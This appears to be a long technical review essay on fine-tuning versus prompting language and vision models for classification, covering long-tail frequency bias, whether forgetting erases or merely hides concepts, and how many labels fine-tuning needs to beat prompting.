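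Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, provide separate evidence that the frequency bias acts mainly on the output. They also trained small modules on CLIP, but classified test images by their nearest neighbours in feature space. Accuracy on the rarest ImageNet-LT categories was 66.1% with the ordinary loss and 66.4% with the balanced one, so correcting for frequency hardly changed the features.

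The researchers also distinguish categories that are rare in the fine-tuning data from those that were rare in pretraining. The balanced loss evened out accuracy between categories with many and few fine-tuning examples, but accuracy remained lower for categories rare in pretraining and was lowest for those rare in both. CLIP's training data weren't available, so the researchers inferred pretraining frequencies from the model's predictions. Some of the categories they count as rare in pretraining may instead be ones that are hard for CLIP to classify.

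This doesn't apply when the starting model has little knowledge to lose. CLIP correctly identifies only about 4% of images in iNaturalist 2018, which covers 8,142 species. After full fine-tuning, Shi and colleagues' model reached 72.7% accuracy both on rare species and overall.

### What a fall in AUC rules out

Correcting the frequency bias amounts to moving the threshold, which can change F1 but not AUC. For example, adding 2.2 to every text's logit gap may turn some answers from no to yes, but it leaves the texts in the same order. This distinction helps in interpreting the moral-classification results.

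A bias that lowers every text's score for a category by the same amount therefore can't reduce AUC. Chen and colleagues measured the losses on loyalty and sanctity in AUC, so this bias alone doesn't explain them. For loyalty in the vignettes, the bias would raise scores rather than lower them, because loyalty is somewhat more common in the training mixture (about 22%) than in the vignettes (14%). Correcting for frequency would make the model answer yes slightly less often.

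Such a bias could still affect AUC in this experiment in two ways. Lower scores are more likely to saturate at exactly 0 and tie with others. Each answer in the joint prompt can also influence the next. If a bias against care changes the care answer from 1 to 0 for some texts but not others, the texts' loyalty scores may shift by different amounts, which can change their order.

Distorted features and missing cases can lower AUC directly. The term missing from Shi and colleagues' correction varies between inputs, so it can move some positives below negatives in the ranking. A rule that ignores family loyalty can likewise move positive stories about families below negatives. A fall in AUC could come from distorted features, missing cases, a shortcut or a different labelling standard.

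The same reasoning applies to results that favour fine-tuning. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, prompted GPT-4o-mini missed as many as 90% of the positive texts for one foundation, while wrongly flagging only 6% of the negatives. A cautious threshold could produce these figures, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the fine-tuned models found more of the positives at the same rate of false alarms. Changing a model's threshold only trades missed positives for false alarms, so it would not close that gap. The prompted models may still have applied a different definition of the foundation from the annotators'.

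### Rare is not the same as subtle

Sanctity is the least common foundation in the training pool, and it may also have fewer obvious cues than care. When a category is both rare and subtle, poor results alone don't show which property is responsible. The place-name experiment with BERT isolated rarity by keeping the label the same and changing only the number of examples. Shi and colleagues compared different categories, but CLIP started with similar accuracy on the common and rare ones, so the rare ones probably weren't just harder.

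*Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning* (Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues, 2026) varied rarity and similarity in separate experiments on vision-language models, which take an image and a prompt and answer in words. Like GPT-4o-mini, these models keep their existing output layer. For each of six image datasets, the researchers chose 20 categories and gave ten many training images and ten very few (750 and 5 per category for photographs of food). Accuracy on the frequent categories rose to nearly 100% within one pass, while accuracy on the rare ones fell below that of the prompted starting model.

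The loss from fine-tuning was measured by scaling down its contribution inside each layer of the language model. With the contribution at zero, recall on the rare categories was 89.2% for food and 77.7% for aircraft, compared with 67.9% and 34.3% in the fine-tuned models. At zero, the layers compute what the original layers would, so these figures show the size of the loss but not whether the fine-tuned weights still contain the knowledge.

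Ben Baruch and colleagues kept the same rare categories and removed more and more of their training images. Recall fell steadily on all six datasets, but at very different rates. Bird and aircraft recall had collapsed by the time the ratio of common to rare images reached about 30 to 1, while food kept most of its recall even beyond 100 to 1. The number of images may matter more here than the ratio. At 30 to 1, a rare bird category had one training image and a rare aircraft category had two, but at 100 to 1 a rare food category still had seven or eight.

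The test of similarity kept the ratio fixed and changed which of the 20 categories were rare. In one split, each rare category closely resembled a common one, as with filet mignon and steak. In five others, the rare and common categories were progressively less alike. Recall on the rare categories fell almost steadily as similarity rose. This is good evidence that resemblance to a common category itself lowers recall, although the rare categories differed between splits and some may have been harder than others.

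Further runs help separate the causes. Repeating the rare images until every category was equally frequent, which adds no new kinds of case, raised recall from 65.7% to 69.9% for food and from 40.8% to 57.4% for birds. For food, this recovered only a small part of the loss, so unequal frequency can't have been the whole cause. LoRA with the ordinary loss gave recall of 65.6% for food and 45.5% for birds, little better than full fine-tuning. This agrees with Shi and colleagues' finding that training few weights does not protect rare categories unless something also corrects for frequency.

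Visual resemblance is one form of subtlety, but a moral category can also be subtle because its instances share few words, as Liu and colleagues argued. They compared moral categories with sentiment, using the same number of training texts for both tasks. This comes closer to isolating the effect of subtlety in language, but they did not match label frequencies or annotator reliability.

Loyalty has a look-alike too, since Mformer tended to classify the disloyal cheerleader's offence as one against authority. But authority is only slightly more common than loyalty in the training mixture. In Ben Baruch and colleagues' experiments, rare categories kept high recall when the numbers of examples were closer to equal, even when they resembled frequent categories. Competition from a similar but more common category is therefore unlikely to explain the losses on loyalty.

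## Whether the concept is lost or only harder to reach

Mai and colleagues brought back their image classifiers' absent categories by adding one constant to the logits, so those classifiers could still tell the categories apart. A language model that gets worse at recognising loyalty might be in the same position. Either its weights no longer hold the distinction, or they still do and the model now answers the training task by default, handling the lighthouse story as if it were one more political tweet. The two hypotheses predict different results in four kinds of test:

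| Test | If the distinction is gone | If it is only harder to reach |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a linear probe to the fine-tuned model's features | The probe does worse than one fitted to the starting model | The probe does about as well |
| Change the prompt | No wording brings the old score back | Some wording does, probably one unlike the training prompt |
| Retrain briefly on the old task | Recovery is slow and limited to what the new examples teach | Recovery is fast and extends to cases the new examples don't cover |
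| Undo part of the weight change | The old skill returns only as the new one disappears | A small reversal restores the old skill and keeps much of the new one |

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, but the standard measure of it doesn't separate these hypotheses. Wang and colleagues define forgetting after $T$ tasks as the average rise in test loss on the earlier tasks since the model learned each of them:

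$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left[L(\theta_T, X_t) - L(\theta_t, X_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta_t$ are the weights after task $t$, and $X_t$ is that task's test set. The loss depends only on the model's outputs, so $F$ can be equally high whether the model has lost the ability to do an old task or still has it but gives other answers.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, measured two kinds of forgetting in image classifiers. Shallow forgetting is a drop in the network's own accuracy, and deep forgetting is a drop in the accuracy of a linear probe trained on its features. Mixing a few old images into the new training data protected the features, but protecting the output layer took far more of them. Networks that started from pretrained weights showed almost no deep forgetting. This doesn't always hold, since the probes that Mukhoti and colleagues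 fitted to CLIP did lose accuracy.

### Inferring the wrong task

In 2023, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan argued that language models keep abilities they seem to lose. They proposed that a model implicitly infers from the prompt which task to do, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the fine-tuning data. They tested this with "conjugate prompting", which makes a prompt look less like that data while requiring the same ability. Most of the data was in English, so they translated prompts into other languages. This recovered some abilities that the models no longer showed in English, including in-context learning that instruction training had weakened.

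Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, write the idea as a formula. If $\theta$ stands for the task that the model infers, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_\theta P(y \mid \theta, x)\,P(\theta \mid x)$$

The first factor is how the model carries out a task, and the second is how strongly the input triggers that task. Suppose the lighthouse story can trigger either the general question about betrayal, which gives it a score of 0.95, or the rule learned from tweets, which gives it 0.05. If the starting model gives the general question a weight of 0.9 and the tweet rule 0.1, the story's score is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. If fine-tuning lowers the general question's weight to 0.2, the score drops to 0.23 and the answer changes from yes to no, although the model can carry out both tasks exactly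 as before.

Jiang and colleagues used function vectors to find out which factor changes in practice. A function vector is a sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens. Adding it to the model's internal state can make the model perform the corresponding task. The researchers fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on sequences of new tasks, then added back the starting model's vector for an older task. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, this raised the average score by 7.3 points in one set of runs. In another case, subtracting the vector of the newly learned task raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1. They conclude that new tasks overshadow the old ones without overwriting them. The size of the recovery is probably overstated, because they tried adding the vector at five layers and reported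 the best result.

A different prompt can also lower the score. After Llama-2-7B was trained on a sequence of classification tasks, its HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples in the prompt, and from 59.0 to 24.2, about what guessing would give, with five worked examples. A low score with one prompt, or even with several, therefore doesn't prove that the ability is gone.

### Facts that come back

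In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over existing abilities, which return after a few steps of further training. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested brief retraining under controlled conditions in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of this fine-tuning, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

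At each point in training, the researchers took a copy of the model, retrained it on half of the old questions for one pass, and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the untrained half was close to 100% for the first 150 steps and still 96% at the end. The model can't work out one person's birthday from another's, so the retraining can't have taught it the missing facts, and it must have had them all along. Zheng and colleagues call this kind of loss spurious forgetting, and attribute it to a decline in "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a given task.

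The same test is harder to interpret for a concept. Fifty labelled stories about loyalty help a model judge a fifty-first, so a quick recovery could be new learning rather than renewed access to a concept the model still had. A fair test would give the same stories to a comparable model that had never recognised loyalty and check whether it improved more slowly. Zheng and colleagues' example from safety training has this weakness. Ten examples were enough to lower the safety score of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 100% to 0%, and ten refusals of harmful requests brought it back to about 99%. But that score measures only how often the model resists harmful requests, so a model that had learned to refuse everything would score equally well.

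*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) explains how so many facts can disappear and return together. The researchers also used invented biographies, but divided the possible answers (cities, employers and so on) into two sets, one for people in group A and the other for people in group B. After the model had learned both groups, they fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from B's set. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered even though A never reappeared in training, and then began a slow decline.

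Their explanation starts from what the questions have in common. In a simplified model, each fact has a key

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is a unit vector shared by all facts, $e_i$ is a random unit vector specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ is the degree of sharing. Training on a new fact $b$ moves the hidden state $h_a$ of an old fact $a$ in proportion to $k_b \cdot k_a$. The specific parts are nearly at right angles to each other, so this product is close to $\alpha$ for every pair, and

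$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average slope of the loss on the new facts. Nothing on the right depends on $a$, so all the old facts move in the same direction by the same amount. This raises the logits of B's answers for everyone, and group A's correct answers lose to them. Among A's own set of answers, however, the correct one usually still ranks first.

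The recovery comes from normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed size. As the shared shift grows, the part specific to each fact makes up a smaller share of the state. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, this makes them harder to tell apart, so training reverses the shift. Changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating, causing the slow decline.

Palit and colleagues then tested a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, on facts it could already recall. When they fine-tuned it on invented people with randomly assigned employers and cities, recall of the old facts collapsed, then partly recovered. When they used real products and their manufacturers instead, recall never recovered. In both cases, removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The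 edit also made the model lose some of the new facts.

The products probably differ from the invented people because the type of product is a clue to the type of manufacturer, so the shared shift stays useful. Labels for a moral category are similar to the products, since the training is meant to teach the model what the positive examples share. If the same explanation applies to these labels, training longer on the same tweets would not restore a suppressed concept.

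### Suppression is fast and loss is slow

Whether an ability is hidden or lost can also depend on how long the training lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small models on an artificial grammar with several equivalent ways to expand each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of these expansions. The models soon stopped producing the other half, but they could still interpret it in the input for orders of magnitude more steps, and their features for the two halves stayed nearly identical during that time.

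Luo and colleagues trace the difference to two kinds of weight change. With Adam, the optimiser they used, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$. If every step points the same way, the weight moves a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps. If the steps point in random directions, they partly cancel and the distance is only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. To cover a distance $D$ therefore takes

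$$t_{\text{steady}} \approx \frac{D}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{random}} \approx \left(\frac{D}{\eta}\right)^2$$

steps. The results at three learning rates fit this pattern, with suppression following the first formula and the decay of features the second. A learning rate ten times lower would delay suppression by a factor of ten and the decay by a factor of a hundred.

A model trained on English and French text behaved similarly. When fine-tuned on English alone, it almost stopped writing French in well under 100 steps, but its features for French began to deteriorate only later. The model recovered French immediately if the researchers put it back into the training data before this deterioration began, but relearned it much less well after that. French was therefore only harder to reach at first, and began to be lost later.

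This makes it more plausible that short training runs on small labelled sets hide a concept rather than erase it. The smallest moral-classification run had only about 120 updates. But step counts can't be compared directly across models or learning rates. Luo and colleagues also mainly studied training that narrows the range of a model's outputs, where no label contradicts what the model had already learned.

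### Undoing part of the weight change

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned five Llama models to answer factual questions from memory. They sorted the training facts by how often the starting model could already complete them correctly. Accuracy rose as the training set grew from 60 to 240 questions, peaked there, and was usually lower at 1,920. The table gives Llama-3-8B's accuracy, in per cent, on new questions about the same topics. The last two columns show what happened after 1,920 questions when the researchers reset the weights that had changed most to their original values:

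| How often the starting model knew the training facts | 240 questions | 1,920 questions | 20% of weights reset | 60% of weights reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 | 1.5 |
| Up to 25% of the time | 58.0 | 52.4 | 58.3 | 1.1 |
| 25–50% | 59.3 | 58.8 | 62.2 | 1.6 |
| 50–75% | 59.1 | 57.7 | 58.9 | 0.5 |
| Over 75% | 54.0 | 55.2 | 58.7 | 0.6 |

Increasing the training set from 240 to 1,920 facts lowers performance sharply only when the model barely knew those facts, and the drop disappears for the facts it knew best. Ye and colleagues' headline figure of up to 14% compares 1,920 unknown facts with 240 partly known ones, so it reflects how well the model knew the facts as well as how many there were. A set of 240 is also not a good size for every task, since small samples did the most harm in the moral-classification experiment.

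Resetting 20% of the weights removed about 92% of the total change and improved accuracy in every row. So most of the change was unnecessary for answering the questions, and some of it was harmful. The improvement doesn't prove that the fine-tuned weights still held the lost facts, because the reset copies the original values back in. Palit and colleagues' edit is better evidence that they did, since one direction per matrix seems too little to store thousands of facts.

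The collapse at 60% came when only about 1% of the change remained, so the model was almost the starting model again. Yet the starting model could complete many of these facts when the researchers phrased them as statements. It had probably just never learned to answer in the required form. If so, the knowledge was present before fine-tuning, and a slight change in the weights made it accessible.

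### Intact features and wrong answers

A successful probe shows that the features still separate the categories, but the model's own output layer may no longer use them correctly. Suppose a model has the features (1, 0) for stories with betrayal and (0, 1) for stories without, and its output weights (1, −1) give them scores of 1 and −1. Fine-tuning on tweets then rotates the features of stories by 90 degrees, to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The rotation loses no information, and a new probe with weights (1, 1) separates the two kinds of story perfectly. But the model's own weights now give both kinds a score of −1, so its AUC drops from 1 to 0.5.

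Ruscio and colleagues found something like this in a real model, OLMo-1B. They taught it which of two colours went with each of 32 numbered objects, then taught it a second set of pairings. One update during the second stage sharply increased the loss on the first set. Using half of the objects, the researchers fitted a rotation that mapped the features after the update back towards those before it. Applying this rotation at an early layer for the other half removed most of the increase in loss and restored the earlier accuracy.

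The repair rotated the features, which left all distances between them unchanged. On average, the repaired features were slightly further from their original positions than the unrepaired ones. Their orientation relative to the later layers mattered because those layers were fitted to the old orientation. In other cases the same method helped less or did harm, so misaligned features explain only some failures.

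Behaviour could also improve with almost no gain in the model's ability to tell the answers apart. In the experiments on film reviews and news topics, Ruscio and colleagues cleared the optimiser's running average of past gradients partway through the second task and continued training. Pythia-410M's final accuracy on sentiment over the full vocabulary was 6.3 percentage points higher than without the reset, but its accuracy between the two sentiment labels alone rose by less than 0.1 points. The reset made the model more likely to answer with a sentiment label, but hardly better at choosing the right one.

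### The same error for the user

The drops in AUC for loyalty and sanctity fit either hypothesis. Users of OpenAI's fine-tuning service can't inspect or edit the weights of GPT-4o-mini, so they could run only two of the four tests, rewording the prompt and retraining. Rewording is the easier place to start. If the fine-tuned model misses the betrayal in the lighthouse story when asked for a row of digits, but finds it when asked in a full sentence or in French, the model still has the concept.

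Whether a concept is lost or only harder to reach affects how much work it takes to repair the model. If it is only harder to reach, a new prompt, a constant added to some logits or a short retraining run may be enough. If it is lost, the repair requires examples that cover the concept again, or a return to the starting model. Some repairs work without showing which was the case. *HyperRepair* (2026) keeps the fine-tuned weights frozen and adds a separate pathway that corrects the outputs, so the recovered ability could come from either the weights or the pathway.

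For someone who relies on the deployed classifier, the error is the same whether the concept is lost or only harder to reach. If the classifier labels the lighthouse story 0, the betrayal goes unflagged, even if a probe on the model's features would have found it. Tests of a deployed system therefore need to use the prompt, threshold and output that its users will get.

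## What labels can teach that a prompt cannot

A prompted model can understand a concept well and still disagree with the people whose labels it has to reproduce. A short definition of loyalty doesn't settle whether "Happy Fourth of July!" counts, but annotators have to decide, and a model can learn their decisions from the labels. This is the best argument for fine-tuning, and it helps explain why small fine-tuned classifiers often beat much larger prompted models.

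### Where annotators draw the line

*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) studies a scheme with 15 categories for what one political actor does to another. If an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the label is "threaten". If he goes through with it, the label becomes "protest", and if he ends it after negotiations, "yield", which the scheme counts as cooperation. Military movements short of force count as mobilisation, but sending peacekeepers to help counts as aid. Someone who knew only the category names would get several of these wrong.

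He and colleagues tested how much of this a prompt can convey, using four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The average F1 across categories was 0.457 when the prompt contained only the category names. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and worked examples with rules for difficult cases raised it to 0.633. The full set of rules made little difference on the simpler question of whether an action was cooperation or conflict (0.893 without it, 0.914 with it).

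So written rules convey some of the coders' conventions, but these models did not apply them consistently. When the researchers listed the same entries in reverse order, 21.2% of the answers changed. An older system scored 0.824 after experts turned the codebook into hand-written test sentences and a decision tree. Larger models may well follow a codebook more faithfully.

According to *Codebook LLMs* (2024), models often do reasonably well without examples on concepts that are common and simply defined in their pretraining data, but political scientists need models to apply each concept as their own codebook defines it. One such codebook has 142 categories.

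If a model already has the concept, a few labels can be enough to show where annotators draw the line. Suppose each text has a degree of loyalty between 0 and 1, the model measures it correctly, and the annotators mark every text above some unknown point. If the texts and the point are equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, $n$ labels leave the line somewhere in an interval whose expected width is

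$$\frac{2}{n+2}$$

This falls from 0.1 after 18 labels to 0.02 after 98, though disagreement between annotators would slow the decline. Learning such a line only moves the threshold, so it can raise F1 but not AUC. Other conventions need more than a new threshold. For example, no threshold on "protest" would cause the end of a hunger strike to be labelled as cooperation.

### Bombings and "Unknown"

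Meher (2026), in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, compared fine-tuned and prompted models on the Global Terrorism Database, which sorts attacks into nine types. There were three fine-tuned classifiers. ConfliBERT's pretraining consisted of texts about armed conflict, Confli-mBERT started from the general-purpose model ModernBERT, and ConflLlama started from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Confli-mBERT's training set held 170,623 incidents from before 2017, and the test was a sample of 2,000 later ones. The table gives F1 for these classifiers and the three best prompted models:

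| Attack type | ConfliBERT | Confli-mBERT | ConflLlama | Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | DeepSeek V3.2, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Kidnapping | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Assassination | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Armed assault | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
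| Attack on a facility | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Hijacking | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Unarmed assault | 0.55 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| Barricade incident | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Unknown | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Gemini matched the fine-tuned classifiers on bombings, and the other two prompted models did nearly as well. Words such as "detonated" make these incidents easy to recognise. All three prompted models did very poorly on "Unknown". Meher explains that this is a residual category for incidents with no features that point to another type, and that a model can't learn what the coders meant by it without seeing their labels.

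The prompt may be partly responsible for the collapse. It included an instruction to choose "Unknown" for vague or unclear descriptions, but none of its five worked examples had that label. (Meher calls the test zero-shot, but the appendix includes the examples.) It also required probabilities that add up to one, which doesn't suit incidents with several labels. One example assigns 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to three types, so the 0.5 threshold used for Confli-mBERT would leave that incident with no label. The collapse therefore shows that one sentence of instruction didn't adequately explain "Unknown", but a different prompt might.

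The fine-tuned classifiers got 73% to 80% of incidents completely right, and Gemini got 66%. ConflLlama got 73%, while a prompted Llama 3.1 of the same size got 31%. That is the closest thing in this study to a before-and-after comparison. But much of the gap between Gemini and the classifiers comes from the residual category. Averaged over the other eight types, Gemini's F1 is 0.67, lower than ConfliBERT's 0.72 but higher than ConflLlama's 0.62 and Confli-mBERT's 0.58.

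Gemini also had the highest F1 on hijackings and barricade incidents. Confli-mBERT did badly on both, although its training loss gave rare types far more weight than common ones. The sample contained only about ten of each, so these scores are uncertain, but they are consistent with the evidence that fine-tuning works worst on rare categories.

The training set was large, with about 170,000 labels. The test incidents came from the same database, were coded under the same nine definitions, and differed from the training incidents mainly in date. Meher's results are strong evidence that labels convey the coders' conventions, but they don't show how well the classifiers would do on reports from another source.

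### How many labels it takes

Before 2025, studies usually found that small fine-tuned classifiers beat large prompted models on data like the training set. Bucher and Martini (2024), in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*, compared the two on several political texts. Their best classifier judged the tone of *New York Times* coverage of the economy correctly 92% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4 and 86% for Claude 3 Opus. The gap was much wider when the task was to judge whether tweets supported Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court. The best classifier was right 94% of the time, GPT-4 58% and Claude 3 Opus 61%.

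Their third result looks like a mistake. The best classifier scored 89% at detecting anger in German political texts, while GPT-4 scored 20% and Claude 15%. Always answering "no anger" would have scored 71%. If the models answered only yes or no, reversing every answer would give 80% and 85%, so the answers were probably miscoded. The models may have recognised anger nearly as well as the classifiers did.

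Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, measured the number of labels at which fine-tuning overtakes prompting. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on growing samples from eight datasets and compared them with prompted models, including GPT-4o-mini. The break-even point is the sample size beyond which the fine-tuned model has the higher average F1. Because results vary between runs, they also calculated a stricter point, where the better method's mean minus one standard deviation exceeds the other's mean plus one. The table gives both for the best model of each kind, with the stricter count in brackets:

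| Task | Categories | Labels needed to beat a prompt without examples | Labels needed to beat a prompt with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST2) | 2 | 350 (900) | 9,000 (20,000) |
| Same meaning or not (MRPC) | 2 | 350 (500) | 375 (700) |
| Grammatical or not (CoLA) | 2 | 350 (700) | 500 (never) |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 2 | 4,250 (6,000) | 5,000 (never) |
| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 40 (60) | 300 (800) |
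| Types of question (TREC) | 6 | 30 (50) | 250 (600) |
| User requests (SNIPS) | 7 | 30 (40) | 50 (never) |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 14 | 40 (40) | 50 (100) |

Pecher and colleagues put the average at 100 labels, but that figure seems to pool all the models, including weak prompted ones. When the comparison is with the best model prompted without examples, the eight counts in the table have a mean of 680 labels and a median of 195. The counts range from 30 to 4,250, so neither the mean nor the median is much use for planning.

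Tasks with two categories needed far more labels than tasks with several. This may be because a classifier with many categories has more conventions to learn, such as which of two similar topics a news story belongs to. But the gap may also come from the particular two-category tasks. BoolQ requires understanding a passage, which is hard for a small model like BERT, and large models already classify sentiment well from a prompt.

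Examples in the prompt can convey conventions too. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotion, models improved little at two-way classification beyond 16 to 32 examples, but with many categories they kept improving as the number rose towards 128. Fine-tuning therefore has less of an advantage now that a prompt can hold several hundred examples than it did when inputs were short.

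With small samples, the choice of examples can matter more than the method. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, fine-tuned an image model on one satellite image per category. Accuracy ranged from under 50% to over 80%, depending on which images they drew. On their benchmark, plain full fine-tuning did about as well as more elaborate methods, without the overfitting many would expect.

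Pecher and colleagues' counts also apply only to test texts from the same dataset as the training texts. On texts from a new source, there may be no number of labels at which a fine-tuned model matches a prompted one. Even after training on 30,000 labels, Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below the prompted version of the same model in most comparisons.

### The same model, trained and prompted

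Most of these comparisons set a small fine-tuned model against a large prompted one. Mosbach and colleagues instead compared the two methods on OPT models of the same size, testing them on misleading sentence pairs. When their 16 examples came from MultiNLI, fine-tuning scored 9 percentage points higher than prompting at 6.7 billion parameters and 8 points higher at 13 billion, and the two methods were level at 30 billion.

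When the researchers chose among saved versions of each fine-tuned model by in-distribution accuracy, only the largest models did well on the misleading pairs. Smaller models also did well when the choice was based on out-of-distribution accuracy. Training had therefore produced versions that generalised, but selection using the usual validation set missed them. Increasing the sample from 16 to 128 examples improved the larger models' out-of-distribution accuracy, but the smallest models' stayed low.

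Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used larger samples in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of one task at a time, then compared it with the starting model on other datasets for the same task. The fine-tuned model consistently did better at detecting paraphrases and judging whether one sentence implies another, even when the starting model had examples in its prompt. It did about as well on sentiment and worse at writing summaries and questions.

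Yang and colleagues suggest that classification transfers better because the possible answers stay the same, whereas a good summary of a scientific review is very different from a good summary of a news story. Results also differed between classification tasks, which is more relevant here. Fine-tuning didn't help Llama-2 with sentiment, which it was already good at. Even on product reviews like the training data, the fine-tuned model scored slightly below the prompted one.

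When Stacey and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on inference between sentences in 2025, its average accuracy on unseen sets fell, reversing the earlier result for Llama-2-7B and the OPT models. The most likely reason is that the older models did the task poorly from a prompt, so training could teach them a skill, while GPT-4o-mini could already do it and training mostly disrupted that ability. However, the two experiments used different training and test sets. Fine-tuning a weak and a strong model on the same labels, and testing both on the same unseen sets, would show whether this explanation is right.

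Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, matched model and examples on 23 difficult reasoning and language tasks, using Google's open Gemma-2 models. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

| Parameters | 30 examples, prompted | 30 examples, fine-tuned | About 150 examples, prompted | About 150 examples, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
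| 2 billion | 37.2 | 27.3 | 37.6 | 50.7 |
| 9 billion | 57.1 | 52.8 | 56.6 | 69.7 |
| 27 billion | 64.6 | 62.6 | 64.2 | 72.6 |

Fine-tuning overtook prompting somewhere between 30 and 150 examples, close to Pecher and colleagues' average. Prompting did not improve with the extra examples. Fine-tuning a model on prompts that contained examples beat both methods at every size, reaching 81.8% for the largest model.

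The experiment favoured fine-tuning in two ways. The prompts contained examples but no description of the task, so prompting lost one of its main advantages. And the test questions came from the same tasks as the examples, so the results don't show how the models' performance changed elsewhere. Gemini 1.5 Pro, prompted with examples, scored 76.6%, above the largest Gemma after ordinary fine-tuning (72.6%) but below the same Gemma fine-tuned on prompts with examples (81.8%).

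### Learning something entirely new

Another problem with natural-language tests is that a model may have seen the task, or even the test questions, in pretraining. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* by inventing grammars that generate strings of symbols. They gave 18 open models strings from one grammar, either in the prompt or as training data, without instructions. They then used AUC to measure how often each model gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than similar strings with one error.

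Every model's AUC exceeded 0.99 after fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, average AUC ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral, and it depended heavily on which symbols the grammar used. Fine-tuning was therefore better on the grammar used for training, though prompting came close in a few models. Ghosh and colleagues then tested both methods on versions of the grammar with one to five rules changed. The two did equally well, and both succeeded only when a single rule had changed.

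Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless recommend prompting for out-of-distribution tasks, arguing that it leaves the model's general abilities intact. The argument is reasonable, but their experiment with grammars doesn't test it, because the grammars were new to the models and there was no earlier grasp of them to lose. When Ghosh and colleagues repeated Mosbach and colleagues' comparison on MultiNLI, they also found that fine-tuning generalised better out-of-distribution.

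They object that several studies favouring prompting trained their models for only one to five passes through the data, which may be too few. Ghosh and colleagues allowed up to 50 passes, and Mosbach and colleagues used 40. The objection also applies to the moral-classification experiment, which trained GPT-4o-mini on moral labels for one to three passes. More passes might have improved the model's results on new sources, or made it memorise 40 tweets more thoroughly.

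The strongest controlled evidence for prompting concerns facts. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented information either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, then asked questions that required inference from it. One set of training sentences named a fictional celebrity and then described her, for example as the director of a certain film. In the test, the model had to supply the name when given the description. It was almost always right when all the sentences were in its prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

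A score near zero is worse than guessing among the four options, which would give about 25%. The fine-tuned model always preferred names that had followed a description in other training sentences. Some of the failure is therefore a bias towards outputs it was trained to produce, much like the bias towards trained categories in image classifiers, so the score doesn't prove that the model failed to store the fact.

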